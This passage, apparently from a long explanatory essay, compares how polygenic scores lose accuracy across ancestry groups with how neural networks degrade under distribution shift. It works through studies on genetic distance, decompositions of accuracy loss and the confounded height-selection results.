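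This makes a strong correlation with distance almost inevitable. Ding and colleagues show that, if every variant has a small effect, the uncertainty in the formula depends on a quantity almost perfectly correlated with principal-component distance. The calculation also assumes that each variant has the same effect in everyone, so it cannot capture the kind of change that Wang and colleagues found for lymphocytes. Ding and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and that it makes their figure an upper bound on the real accuracy.

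In their own data, the bound is too high for neutrophil count. Neutrophils are another type of white blood cell, and one variant strongly affects their number in people of African ancestry. The variant is so rare in the white British sample that the score leaves it out, so the formula overestimates the score's accuracy for African American patients. Patients further from the GWAS sample had slightly lower neutrophil counts on average, but slightly higher scores.

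Ding and colleagues also compared the height score with patients' measured heights. They divided the patients into 20 bins by distance from the training data and found a correlation of −0.92 between distance and accuracy. This check uses real outcomes, but averaging within bins removes most of the individual variation that dominates the analysis by Wang and colleagues. Earlier group comparisons, some of which found a nearly straight-line decline in accuracy, have the same limitation. Averaging over many traits can also hide exceptions such as white-cell counts.

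A newer study with large bins shows the same pattern. Saunders, Vrieze and Liu (2026), in *Insights into the Cross-Population Transferability of Polygenic Scores for Substance Use*, tested scores for smoking and drinking in 217,812 participants in All of Us, an American health study. They used 20 bins. For whether someone had ever smoked regularly, each bin held more than 10,000 people, and the correlation between distance and accuracy was −0.96 for the score built on people of European ancestry. The correlation was only −0.33 for the score built from a much smaller GWAS of people of African ancestry.

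| Study | What the researchers plotted against distance | Strength of the link |
|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Accuracy expected from the model, per person, 84 traits | Average correlation −0.95 |
| Ding and colleagues | Measured accuracy for height, 20 bins | Correlation −0.92 |
| Saunders and colleagues | Measured accuracy for ever having smoked regularly, 20 bins, European-ancestry score | Correlation −0.96 |
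| Wang and colleagues | Squared error for height, per person | 0.51% of variance, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.07 |

These results are compatible. Average accuracy usually falls with distance, often quite smoothly. Wang and colleagues object to inferring from this trend that distance largely determines how accurate a prediction will be for an individual. They seem right, because theirs is the only analysis in the table that compares individual predictions with actual outcomes.

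Even so, the studies with strong correlations give good reasons to prefer a continuous distance to ancestry labels. Ding and colleagues found that the expected accuracy for height was 0.71 for both the closest tenth of Hispanic and Latino patients and the most distant tenth of patients with European ancestry. They could also estimate accuracy for the 6% of patients who didn't fit any ancestry group. Saunders and colleagues found that accuracy declined with distance within the European-ancestry group. The score explained 12.7% of the variation in whether people had ever smoked regularly among the closest tenth and 8.7% among the most distant tenth.

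### When measures of accuracy disagree

R² can fall when a score's errors stay the same, as in the earlier example of an allele that varied less in the new population, or even when they shrink. Wang and colleagues found that for triglycerides, lymphocyte count and white-cell count, R² was near zero in people genetically far from the GWAS sample, yet their individual errors were smaller than those of people close to it.

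Prediction error can fall with distance from the GWAS sample, even as the score explains less of the trait's variance, if the trait itself varies less. Suppose the variance is 1 near the sample and the score explains 10% of it, which leaves a mean squared error of 0.9. Further away, the variance is 0.7 and the score explains none of it, so the mean squared error is 0.7.

Wang and colleagues give further reasons to be cautious about R². It can be low even when a model is exactly right, if the outcome also depends on many things outside the model. It also changes if researchers transform the trait, for example by taking logarithms. A difference in R² between two groups may therefore reflect differences in their living conditions or in how researchers processed the data, as well as in how well the score works.

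For diseases, doctors often care about other measures, such as precision, the share of people flagged as high-risk who have the disease, and recall, the share of people with the disease whom the score flags. Precision matters more when treatment is risky, and recall when it is safe and widely available. Wang and colleagues found that the two measures changed with distance in similar ways for asthma. For type 2 diabetes, precision was roughly constant at medium and large distances, while recall rose far from the GWAS sample.

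It would be a mistake to conclude that the diabetes score works better in distant populations. The researchers flagged anyone whose score was above a fixed cut-off, the 75th percentile in the GWAS sample. If scores run higher in a distant group for reasons unrelated to diabetes, more people there will pass the cut-off and recall will rise. An invented example shows how far this can go:

| | Near group | Distant group |
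|---|---|---|
| People with diabetes | 5% | 8% |
| People the score flags | 25% | 50% |
| Recall | 40% | 50% |
| Precision | 8% | 8% |

In the distant group, the score is no better than a coin toss. It flags half of the people with diabetes because it flags half of everyone, and 8% of those it flags have diabetes because 8% of the whole group does. Recall has gone up and precision has held steady, even though the score no longer helps identify who has diabetes. Wang and colleagues do not show that anything this extreme happened with their diabetes score, but the example shows why precision and recall need to be reported with the share of people flagged and the disease rate in each bin.

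### Distance for neural networks

Researchers can do much the same with a network by taking one layer's activations for every training input, finding their centre, and measuring how far a new input's activations are from it. They can also use activations to measure the distance between whole datasets. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) derives upper limits on a model's error on new data from its error on old data and the size of the shift, and its theory applies equally to raw inputs and learned representations. The actual error may be well below these limits.

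One common measure, the proxy-A distance, uses a second model that learns to tell the old data from the new. Its usual formula is 2(1 − 2e), where e is the second model's error rate. The distance is 0 if the datasets are indistinguishable, because the second model is then wrong half the time, and 2 if the second model is never wrong.

*Validity in machine learning for extreme event attribution* (2025) applied this to models that estimate how much climate change has altered the odds of extreme weather. The proxy-A distance from the present-day climate was 0.405 for the pre-industrial climate and 1.378 for the end of this century under high emissions. Calibration error, the gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, was about five times as large for the future climate (0.00632 against 0.00126). Calibration error also became a poorer guide to errors in the estimated change in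 an event's odds.

The correlation between distance and error can be fairly weak even for averages. *No Epoch Like the Present* (2026) compared the rise in error of machine-learning emulators, which approximate slow climate simulations, with the distance between their training and test data. The correlation was 0.57 for northern mid-latitudes but only 0.27 for emulators trained on data from March to May.

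Low distance from the training data is weak evidence of safety when the concern is a confounded feature, because distance depends only on the inputs and does not reflect changes in how inputs relate to outcomes. When the north and south switched diets in the earlier example, the score began to rank people the wrong way round, but nobody's distance from the GWAS sample changed. Similarly, if two hospitals swapped their metal tokens, the new scans would look much like the training scans, but a network that relied on the tokens would get many of them wrong.

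### Accuracy on the line

Much of the machine-learning research on this question uses a different plot, in which each point is one network. The horizontal axis shows the network's accuracy on held-back data similar to the training data, and the vertical axis shows its accuracy on shifted data. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found that the points often fall close to a straight line. This pattern appeared for variants of two standard image collections and for satellite and wildlife photographs, among others. It was weaker for some artificial image distortions and for tissue slides from different hospitals.

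The usual way to write the relationship is:

Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(new accuracy)

The function Φ⁻¹ converts an accuracy into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. If a is 2, a network with 97.7% accuracy on old data gets about 84% on new data, and one with 84% gets about 69%. Both lose a lot of accuracy, but the better network stays ahead. *Data Curation Matters* (2025) explains that researchers use R² to judge how well the line fits, and that a line that fits well can be used to forecast a network's accuracy on new data.

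A shortcut should produce the opposite pattern, because it raises accuracy on old data and lowers it on data where the shortcut fails. Many researchers therefore took accuracy on the line as a sign that harmful shortcuts are rare in practice. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that it reflects the choice of tests instead. They set out conditions under which a shift can reliably reveal reliance on spurious features, and show that a strong positive correlation between accuracy on old and new data should not appear under those conditions. Most popular benchmarks have such a correlation, so by this argument they cannot show whether removing spurious features helps. That seems right as advice for testing methods that remove shortcuts. However, researchers who keep only the benchmarks where accuracy is off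 the line can't use them to estimate how common harmful shortcuts are.

In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds or thousands of varied networks for each of the existing benchmarks and recorded which test examples each network got right. They then searched for a subset of examples on which networks with higher accuracy on old data did worse. They used some of the networks to choose the subset and different ones to check it, so a quirk of the first set of networks could not produce the result.

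In one benchmark, networks learned from four collections of chest X-rays to tell whether a scan showed any abnormality, and were tested on scans from a fifth. Across all 71,433 test scans, the correlation between the networks' accuracy on the original collections and their accuracy on the fifth was 0.86. On a subset of 55,000 scans, 77% of the total, it was −0.60. The better networks must therefore have gained more on the remaining 23% than they lost on this subset. Networks that were better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions, including some affecting the lining of the lungs.

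In a benchmark of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, the correlation was 0.89 overall but −0.77 on a subset of up to 1,000 images, about 16% of the total. Images in the subset tended to be infrared or to show partly hidden animals. The other images looked more like the training data, with animals in the middle of the frame in daylight. Subsets with a negative correlation were much smaller in other benchmarks. In one that tests networks on sketches, only 6% of the images formed a subset with a correlation of −0.3 or below.

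The search was designed to find such subsets, so their existence doesn't show what would happen on a typical group of new inputs. Random subsets kept the positive correlation. Subsets of the images that most networks got wrong had only a weak one, so the selected examples are not simply the hardest. A negative correlation could still have causes other than shortcuts. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels in the training data, together with features irrelevant to the task, can be enough to produce one. The fifth chest X-ray collection might also label borderline scans differently from the other four, which would lower the measured accuracy of a network that had learned the original labelling well. The subset study is strong evidence that an overall correlation can hide large failures, but weaker evidence that shortcuts cause them.

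### Applying the genetic lessons to networks

The case for measuring distance continuously also applies fairly directly to neural networks. Labels such as "new hospital" are as coarse as labels such as "East Asian", since some scans from a new hospital will look much like the training scans and others won't. *Beyond Discrete Ancestry Groups* (Li and Cui, 2026) proves that the best possible classifier given a person's exact position on the ancestry continuum makes no more errors than the best possible classifier given only the person's group.

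The proof assumes ideal classifiers, and real ones have limited data. Li and Cui tested this with a pretrained network that makes a prediction for one patient when given labelled examples from others. In 18 tasks, it predicted the course of three cancers from molecular data for patients of African ancestry. One version used all the other available patients with African ancestry as examples, and another used the 100 patients genetically closest to the one in question. The closest 100 gave the best average result in only 2 tasks, against 6 for the ancestry group. A third version, which added patients who were genetically further away but had similar molecular data, did best in the other 10. The differences were often smaller than the variation between runs. These results suggest that continuous distance is more useful for measuring a decline in accuracy than for deciding which training data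 to leave out.

Machine-learning researchers can easily adopt the practice of using several metrics, and some already do. Li and Cui plotted two measures against distance: the chance that the model ranks a random patient with the bad outcome above a random patient without it, and a penalty for confident wrong predictions. A model's ranking can stay accurate while its probabilities drift, and only the second measure would show this. *Data Curation Matters* adds a measure that weights rare and common classes equally, because plain accuracy can miss a failure confined to a rare class.

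The warning about individuals also applies to neural networks. Suppose a network is right on 95% of inputs near its training data and 80% of inputs far away, with equal numbers of each. Its error rate is four times as high for the distant inputs, but distance explains only about 5% of the variation in whether an answer is right. A developer who rejected every distant input would lose four right answers for each wrong one, which may be worthwhile for medical scans but not for holiday photographs.

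Developers often want to estimate accuracy on new data before any outcomes are known, as Ding and colleagues did. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared methods for doing this, some of which rely on the network's own confidence. The methods failed on datasets where subgroups had strong spurious correlations. On subgroups without such correlations, the five methods tested did much better, and their forecasts had average rank correlations of 0.64 to 0.79 with actual accuracy. The two sets of results come from different data, so the spurious correlations may not explain the whole gap. Still, one would expect them to cause failures, because a network that has learned a shortcut can be just as confident when the shortcut gives the wrong answer. The neutrophil score has the same weakness, since its expected accuracy doesn't account for a variant that the GWAS missed. In both cases, the only dependable check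 is to collect some real outcomes from the new population.

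## Dividing the loss of accuracy among its causes

Suppose a score explains 10% of the variation in a trait in the GWAS population and 3% in another population. The missing 7 percentage points may come partly from differences in linkage disequilibrium, partly from differences in allele frequency, and partly from alleles that really have different effects in the two populations. How to improve the score depends on these proportions. Pinpointing the causal variants would help if linkage disequilibrium is the main problem, but if the effects differ, researchers need to measure the trait in the second population.

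### Predicting the loss from frequencies and correlations

Geneticists can calculate part of the loss without measuring the trait in the new population at all. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical and empirical quantification of the accuracy of polygenic scores*, derived a formula for relative accuracy, which is a score's R² in the new population divided by its R² in the GWAS population. It is a product of three factors:

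relative accuracy ≈ E × C² × V

E = ρ²h₂² / h₁²

C = Σ r₁r₂ √[p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁))] / Σ r₁²

V = Σ p₁(1 − p₁)β̂² / Σ p₂(1 − p₂)β̂²

Subscripts 1 and 2 refer to the GWAS population and the new one. In E, ρ is the correlation between the causal variants' effects in the two populations, and h² is heritability, the share of a trait's variation that comes from genetic differences. The sums in C and V run over the variants in the score. For each variant, p is the allele frequency, β̂ is the estimated effect and r is the correlation with a nearby causal variant. C compares how strongly the score and the trait vary together in the two populations, and V adjusts for the change in the score's variance.

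If the score has only one variant and E is 1, the formula reduces to (r₂/r₁)². The frequencies cancel because the formula assumes that a causal variant explains the same amount of variation in every population, however common it is there. If the variant's squared correlation with the causal variant is 0.8 in the GWAS population and 0.6 in the new one, relative accuracy is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, a loss of 25%.

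Frequencies matter once there are two variants. Suppose these have the same estimated effect:

| | Variant A | Variant B |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency in the GWAS population | 50% | 50% |
| Frequency in the new population | 50% | 10% |
| Correlation with causal variant, GWAS population | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Correlation with causal variant, new population | 0.9 | 0.6 |

C is (0.81 + 0.54 × 0.6)/1.62 = 0.7, and V is 0.50/0.34 = 1.47, so relative accuracy is 0.49 × 1.47 = 0.72, a loss of 28%. Changing only the frequencies would have caused a loss of 6%, and changing only the correlations a loss of 31%. These don't add up to 28% because variant B, whose weight is now badly wrong, is also rarer in the new population, which reduces the error it causes. There is no single correct way to divide the 28% between the two causes, which is a good reason to report them together, as Wang, Guo and colleagues mostly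 do.

Most of the causal variants are unknown, so the researchers treated any variant as a candidate if it was within 100,000 DNA letters of a variant in the score and had a squared correlation with it above 0.45. They then averaged over the candidates. They took frequencies and correlations from a public panel of sequenced genomes, with fewer than 500 people for each ancestry.

They first tested the method on simulated traits whose causal effects were the same in everyone. Relative accuracy still averaged only 91% in people of South Asian ancestry, 77% in those of East Asian ancestry and 46% in those of African ancestry. The formula predicted these figures to within about 5 points. When the researchers ignored linkage disequilibrium and treated the score's variants as causal, they overestimated accuracy in the African-ancestry group by about 103%, so linkage disequilibrium must have caused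 much of the loss. In the later distance study, Wang, Lin and colleagues put more weight on variant frequencies. They linked the decline for height mainly to the score's variants varying less in distant groups, and found the role of linkage disequilibrium harder to determine.

Wang, Guo and colleagues then built scores for eight real traits and diseases from 313,284 UK Biobank participants. They set E to 1 and compared the predicted loss with the actual one:

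| Ancestry | Average relative accuracy | Share of the loss explained by frequencies and linkage disequilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| South Asian | 72% | 37% |
| East Asian | 64% | 57% |
| African | 24% | 86% |

The percentages in the last column understate how much other causes matter in people of African ancestry, because their total loss is much larger. Multiplying each group's loss by its unexplained share leaves roughly 18 points unexplained for South Asian ancestry, 15 for East Asian and 11 for African, a much smaller decline than the percentages suggest. These figures are rough because the last column averages only over traits with a clear loss.

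The percentages are also probably too high. In simulations with weaker natural selection than the formula assumes, it overestimated the loss by up to 8.5 percentage points. Traits also vary widely around the averages. For height, frequencies and linkage disequilibrium explained 24%, 38% and 72% of the loss in the three groups. The score for LDL cholesterol kept 40% of its accuracy in people of African ancestry, but only 16% without one variant that has an unusually large effect.

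### Testing whether the effects themselves differ

Estimating ρ requires data on the trait. One way is to compare effects across populations. *Causal effects on complex traits are similar for common variants* (Hou, Ding and colleagues, 2023) did this for people of African and European ancestry in the UK Biobank and found an average correlation of only 0.50. An earlier comparison of Japanese and British participants gave 0.85. However, populations also differ in living conditions, and doctors in different countries may define a disease differently. Hou and colleagues note that different diagnostic criteria may explain a low correlation for depression between East Asian and European samples.

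People of mixed ancestry allow a better-controlled test. Many African Americans, for example, have chromosomes made up of long stretches from African ancestors and long stretches from European ancestors. Both kinds of stretch are in the same person, who has had one upbringing and one set of doctors. Hou and colleagues counted the alleles on each kind of stretch separately and gave them separate effects:

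y = Σ (β_A x_A + β_E x_E) + e

Here x_A is the number of copies of an allele on stretches of African ancestry, and x_E is the number on stretches of European ancestry. The sum runs over causal variants, and the model also adjusts for covariates such as age and sex. Across 38 traits in 53,001 people, the correlation between β_A and β_E was 0.95, with a 95% interval of 0.93 to 0.97. Height was the only trait with a correlation clearly below 1, at 0.94.

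The same study explains why comparing ordinary GWAS slopes can suggest differences that don't exist. Suppose two neighbouring variants each raise a trait by 1 unit, both have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8 on African stretches and 0.2 on European ones. A regression on the first variant alone also picks up part of the second's effect, so its slope is 1.8 on African stretches and 1.2 on European ones, although the true effects are identical. Something similar seems to have happened in real data near a group of haemoglobin genes. Hou and colleagues compared slopes at 217 associations and found an overall ratio of 0.82, which rose to 0.93 when they excluded 24 associations for one red-blood-cell measure.

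This design cannot detect whether the environment a person grows up in changes an allele's effect, because the change would occur on both kinds of stretch and β_A and β_E would still match. Hou and colleagues therefore took the gap between 0.95 within people and 0.50 between groups as evidence that environments do modify genetic effects.

*Fine-scale population structure and widespread conservation of genetic effect sizes* (Hu, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) tested that interpretation and reached a different conclusion. The study built scores for 53 traits on 343,047 white British participants in the UK Biobank and applied them to 8,003 participants with mostly African ancestry, whose genomes were on average 11.5% European. For each person, it calculated one score from the European stretches of the genome and another from the African stretches, then regressed the trait on both. If these people's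 environment or the rest of their genome had changed what alleles do, the European stretches should have predicted traits less well in them than in white British people.

In people with both European and African ancestry, the slope for European stretches of the genome was 0.98 times the slope in British participants, give or take 0.07. The slope for African stretches was only about a third as large. Because both kinds of stretches came from the same people, with the same environments, the difference points to linkage disequilibrium and allele frequencies as the main problem.

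Hu and colleagues acknowledge that effects could be imperfectly correlated between the groups but larger on average in people of African ancestry, so that the two differences cancel out, though this would be a strange coincidence across 53 traits. A more serious limitation is that everyone in the study lived in the UK, and effects might differ more between countries. The result also conflicts with the correlation of 0.50, which was also from the UK Biobank. Hu and colleagues suspect that the conflict has to do with how different methods scale and centre allele counts, but they haven't settled the question.

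Other recent work mostly suggests that genetic effects are shared across ancestries. *Quantitative trait loci mapping of gene expression and chromatin accessibility* applied Hou and colleagues' test to cells from 97 people of mixed ancestry from Costa Rica and Colombia, and found that alleles had similar effects on gene activity on European and Latin American stretches of DNA. *Hidden structure in polygenic scores and the challenge of disentangling ancestry interactions* describes high correlations between ancestries as an emerging consensus. However, Krieger (2026), in *Polygenic risk score translation across diverse populations*, still lists ancestry-specific effects among the reasons that scores perform poorly. For common variants in people living in the same country, the evidence for similar effects now seems fairly strong.

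### How shared effects can still give poor portability

When Hu and colleagues simulated traits whose genetic effects were the same in everyone, stretches of African ancestry lost less than half of their predictive power. In the real data, they lost about two-thirds. One possible explanation for the larger loss is that the variants affecting real traits differ more between populations than randomly chosen variants do.

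*Population differentiation of polygenic score predictions under stabilizing selection* (Yair and Coop, 2022) explains how that could happen. Stabilising selection favours people with intermediate values of a trait. It keeps populations' average trait values alike, but it also makes the populations less alike genetically by speeding up the loss of the variants behind the trait. When a population is already near the best value, someone with the rarer allele of a variant is more likely to be too far above or below that value, so selection tends to remove whichever allele is rarer.

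For an allele with effect a, the share of its original contribution to genetic variation that remains in a descendant population is approximately:

share remaining ≈ exp[−F_ST(1 + S/4)], where S = 2Na²/w²

N is the population size, w measures how far people can be from the optimum before selection acts strongly against them, and F_ST measures genetic divergence. Yair and Coop used N = 10,000 and w = 5 in simulations. With these values and an F_ST of 0.1, 90% of the variation remains without selection. With selection, 74% remains for an allele with an effect of 0.1 (S = 8), and 41% remains for an allele with an effect of 0.2 (S = 32). Selection therefore removes variants with large effects fastest, and these are the variants that a GWAS detects most easily.

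New mutations replace the lost variation, but they arise separately in each population. Two populations can end up with the same average height and the same amount of genetic variation in height, but with much of that variation at different places in the genome. In Yair and Coop's simulations, a score from one population lost accuracy in the other even though it included every causal variant in the first population and every effect was estimated perfectly. Better estimates from the first population can't repair this loss, so researchers would have to run a GWAS in the second population to find the variants that matter there.

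Selection also makes average scores misleading. If the alleles in a score happen to become more common in one population, selection shifts allele frequencies elsewhere in the genome to offset the change, which keeps the trait near its optimum. The populations' average scores then differ even though their true genetic averages are nearly the same.

These results come from theory and simulation, and Yair and Coop did not estimate how much of the loss selection causes for any real trait. Selection is consistent with the puzzling pattern in Hu and colleagues' data, and Hu and colleagues also suggest it as a possible cause.

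### Differences inside one ancestry group

Linkage disequilibrium and allele frequencies hardly differ among people of very similar ancestry, so a score should work about equally well in all of them if those were the only causes of lost accuracy. *Variable prediction accuracy of polygenic scores within an ancestry group* (Mostafavi, Harpak and colleagues, 2020) checked this in 337,536 white British participants in the UK Biobank. The study ran each GWAS on a mixed sample and tested the score separately in different groups.

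For diastolic blood pressure, the score's R² was about 1.15 times as high in women as in men. For body mass index, it was 1.4 times as high in the youngest quarter of participants as in the oldest. For years of schooling, it was twice as high in the most deprived quarter as in the least deprived. This twofold gap is about as large as the average gap between people of European and East Asian ancestry. The ratio for blood pressure also depended on the GWAS sample, rising from 1.15 to 1.35 when the sample included only women.

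Mostafavi and colleagues' results don't fit the simple explanation that some groups have more varied environments. If that were the cause, heritability should be lower in groups where the trait varies more. Suppose genetic differences contribute 0.2 to a trait's variance and everything else contributes 0.8, so that a perfect score would have an R² of 20%. If everything else contributes 1.2 in another group, R² there is 0.2/1.4, or 14%. But for all three traits, heritability rose or stayed level as the trait's variance increased.

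They also considered whether different variants matter in different groups, but the correlations between the groups' genetic effects were close to 1. When they re-estimated the effects in each group, they tended to find larger effects where the score worked better. This suggests that the same alleles matter in every group but have a stronger influence in some. If every effect in the example were 1.5 times as large, the genetic variance would be 0.45 and R² would be 0.45/1.25, or 36%. The genetic correlation would still be 1, because multiplying every effect by the same number doesn't change it, but the ratio of slopes that Hu and colleagues used would change.

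Education affects how well-off people are as adults, so sorting people by adult deprivation partly sorts them by schooling, which can distort R² for that trait. The researchers also picked these three traits because earlier work suggested they would vary, so the results don't show how common such differences are. But they do show that a gap between ancestry groups needn't have a genetic cause, since those groups often also differ in age, income and living conditions.

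Scores for behaviour may be especially affected. In the American data that Saunders and colleagues analysed, scores for smoking and drinking built on people of European ancestry kept an average of 3.8% of their accuracy in people of African ancestry. The simulations by Wang, Guo and colleagues, which assumed that variants have the same effects across populations, found that scores kept 46%. The scores and samples differ too much to compare these figures exactly, but differences in linkage disequilibrium and allele frequencies alone seem unlikely to explain so large a gap.

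### Splitting a network's loss step by step

The earlier split of a network's loss of accuracy, into the effects of a changed mix of inputs and a changed relationship between inputs and outcomes, is difficult in practice because nobody can compare the old and new relationships for inputs that occur in only one dataset. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky therefore compare the relationships on a "shared" mix, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both datasets.

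In an invented example, a network reads chest X-rays, which are clear, blurred or taken with a portable scanner. Its original hospitals had no portable scanners.

| Kind of scan | Share at old hospitals | Share at new hospital | Share in shared mix | Error rate at old hospitals | Error rate at new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 75% | 25% | 60% | 4% | 10% |
| Blurred | 25% | 25% | 40% | 24% | 30% |
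| Portable | 0% | 50% | 0% | Unknown | 40% |

The first step is to measure the average error in each place. It is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 24 = 9% at the old hospitals and 30% at the new one, so the network has lost 21 percentage points of accuracy.

The next step is to find the shared mix. Each kind of scan has a weight in the mix proportional to pq/(p + q), where p is its share at the old hospitals and q is its share at the new one. This formula gives 0.1875 for clear scans, 0.125 for blurred ones and 0 for portable ones, so they make up 60%, 40% and 0% of the shared mix.

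Real inputs don't fall into three kinds, so Cai and colleagues train a second model to estimate the probability that an input is old or new. They weight each input by the estimated probability that it came from the other dataset, so inputs that obviously belong to one dataset get almost no weight. In the example, with equal numbers of old and new scans, a clear scan has a 25% chance of being new and a blurred one has a 50% chance. Weighting the old scans by these probabilities gives the same 60:40 mix.

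Now apply both sets of error rates to the shared mix. With the old error rates, the average is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 24 = 12%. With the new ones, it is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 30 = 18%. The loss then splits into three parts:

30 − 9 = (12 − 9) + (18 − 12) + (30 − 18) = 3 + 6 + 12

The first 3 points come from a larger share of familiar scans that the network already found hard. Giving blurred scans more weight in training might help with those. The next 6 points come from a changed relationship between scans and their labels, since the network makes more mistakes on the same kinds of scan. To reduce these mistakes, the developers may need labelled scans from the new hospital or missing information about the patients. The last 12 points come mostly from the unfamiliar portable scans, and the developers should collect more of them.

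Cai and colleagues tested the method on changes in census data whose causes they knew. They trained a model on data from West Virginia to predict whether people had jobs. It was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. They had deliberately left out education, which differs between the two states, and the method correctly attributed much of the loss to a changed relationship between the inputs and employment. Adding education to the West Virginia data raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%.

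In another test, the researchers trained a model only on data from people aged 25 or under. The method attributed the loss of accuracy to unfamiliar inputs, and training on people of all ages raised accuracy on the general population from 66% to 73%. When the training data instead over-represented young people, more of the loss came from familiar but difficult cases, and reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. These results are encouraging, but the researchers introduced a single cause in each test, and real failures seldom have only one.

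Later work has made such splits more detailed. *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, the source of the two-part split, looks for subgroups where either part is especially large, because an average over everyone can hide these subgroups.

### What geneticists know about their inputs

The genetic method of Wang, Guo and colleagues can predict part of a loss before anyone measures the trait in the new population, while the machine-learning method of Cai and colleagues can split a loss among its causes only after researchers collect outcomes from the new data.

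Geneticists can make the prediction because they know a lot about their inputs. A variant is the same variant in every study, and a reference panel lists its frequency and its correlations with other variants. The cause behind a proxy is usually nearby on the chromosome, so there are few candidates. Geneticists also have a theory of how the correlations change. Inherited stretches of chromosome break up at measurable rates, and allele frequencies drift at speeds that depend on population size.

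Learned features have no equivalent of a genetic map. Researchers can measure how a fixed network's features vary and correlate on new inputs, even without knowing the outcomes. But they have no list of true causes to compare the features with, and nothing like a chromosome to narrow the search for those causes. No theory describes how the correlations will change, because they depend on such things as when a hospital buys a new scanner.

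The split can also depend on the network. Cai and colleagues compared two networks that classified land use in satellite images, both trained on images from before 2013 and tested on images from 2016 onwards. In the network with ordinary training, most of the loss came from a changed mix of learned features. The other network had extra training to make its features look the same for old and new images. The changed mix accounted for less of its loss and the changed relationship for more, but the network was no more accurate on the new images.

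In the X-ray example, suppose the network's features don't distinguish clear, blurred and portable scans at all. The mix of features is then the same in the old and new hospitals, so the method assigns all 21 points to a changed relationship. The split differs only because the inputs are described differently, since the hospitals, scans and errors are the same as before. A geneticist can also choose which variants to include in a score, but retraining a network can change every feature at once, so a split calculated for one version of the network may not apply to the next.

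Mostafavi and colleagues' approach is easier to transfer, because it needs only a few facts about each case. Before attributing a drop in accuracy to a new hospital, developers can check how much accuracy already varied within the old hospitals, for example by patient age or scanner type. If a network was always poor on scans of elderly patients, and the new hospital has many more elderly patients, the drop may have little to do with the change of hospital.

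## Checking for confounding with independent data: the case of the height scores

The methods for dividing up a loss of accuracy work only when there is a loss, and a confounded score may keep predicting well as long as the confounding stays the same. Between 2012 and 2018, geneticists published a series of studies that relied on confounded height scores. The confounding became clear only when they could compare the scores with a second large dataset.

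### The claim about northern Europeans

Northern Europeans are taller on average than southern Europeans, possibly because of living conditions. Barton and colleagues note that average height rose in many countries during the last century, and that the children of immigrants are often taller than their relatives in the country their parents left. From 2012, however, several groups reported that alleles associated with greater height were more common in the north, so average polygenic scores rose from south to north.

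Allele frequencies drift at random, so populations will always differ somewhat in their average scores. But drift does not tend to push height-increasing alleles in the same direction. If these alleles are more common in the north across the whole genome, natural selection is a likely explanation, provided that they actually increase height.

Berg and Coop (2014), in *A Population Genetic Signal of Polygenic Adaptation*, turned this reasoning into a test. They used 161 variants associated with height to calculate an average score for each of 52 populations around the world, then asked whether the averages differed more than drift would allow. If the populations had all separated at the same time and never mixed, the test statistic would be:

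Q = Σ(Zₖ − Z̄)² / (2VF)

Zₖ is the average score in population k, Z̄ is the mean of those averages, V is the genetic variance that the score captures, and F measures how far the populations have diverged. The full version also accounts for some populations being more closely related than others. With K populations, drift alone gives a Q of about K − 1.

Most later studies took their weights from the GIANT consortium, which by 2014 had combined 79 GWAS with 253,288 participants of European ancestry. Each GWAS had adjusted for its own principal components. The evidence for selection looked very strong, with p-values usually below 10⁻⁵ and sometimes far below.

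A different kind of test seemed to confirm it. When an allele spreads quickly, its copies all descend from a recent ancestor, so the DNA around them has had little time to accumulate new mutations. Yair Field and colleagues used this pattern in 2016 to estimate which alleles had become more common in Britain over the past 2,000 years or so. Height-increasing alleles tended to be among them.

Researchers knew that population structure might mislead them, and several groups checked their results with family data. The check with about 17,500 sibling pairs was the most convincing, because stratification should not affect comparisons between siblings. Weights estimated from the siblings gave the same south-to-north trend as the GIANT weights, and Field's test also gave a positive result with them.

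### Rebuilding the scores

In 2019, two teams repeated the analyses with weights from the UK Biobank, a single study that was larger than GIANT and in which most participants had similar ancestry. The teams could also work with individual participants' data, whereas GIANT's member studies had supplied only summary results.

In *Reduced signal for polygenic adaptation of height in UK Biobank*, Berg, Harpak and colleagues (2019) compared seven sets of weights. For each set, they divided the genome into 1,700 roughly independent blocks, chose the variant with the smallest p-value in each block, and calculated average scores for populations across Europe.

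| Source of the weights | Participants | South-to-north trend in scores |
|---|---|---|
| GIANT | 253,000 | Strong |
| Earlier sibling study, as first released | 35,000 | Strong |
| Earlier sibling study, corrected | 35,000 | None |
| UK Biobank, British ancestry, adjusted for structure | 337,000 | None |
| UK Biobank, British ancestry, no adjustment | 337,000 | None |
| UK Biobank, European ancestry, adjusted for structure | 459,000 | None |
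| UK Biobank siblings | 35,000 | None |

The sibling study had seemed to rule out confounding, but because of a software error, its released weights had not been properly corrected for population structure. A sign of the error was that the older of the two alleles appeared to increase height at 1,201 of the 1,642 variants that Berg and colleagues selected from the study, when about half would be normal. After the study's researchers fixed the error, it did so at 851 of 1,699.

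Sohail, Maier and colleagues (2019), in *Polygenic adaptation on height is overestimated due to uncorrected stratification*, measured how much of the signal was left. They calculated Q for 19 European populations, where drift alone would give a value of about 18. They did this once with variants that passed the usual GWAS threshold and once with a much larger set that included weaker associations.

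| Source of the weights | Q, variants with p < 5 × 10⁻⁸ | Q, variants with p < 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| GIANT | 48 | 1,100 |
| UK Biobank | 33 | 64 |

With weights from UK Biobank siblings, the excess disappeared. Sibling estimates are much noisier, so this result would be weak evidence by itself, but it is consistent with the sharp fall in the other UK Biobank analysis.

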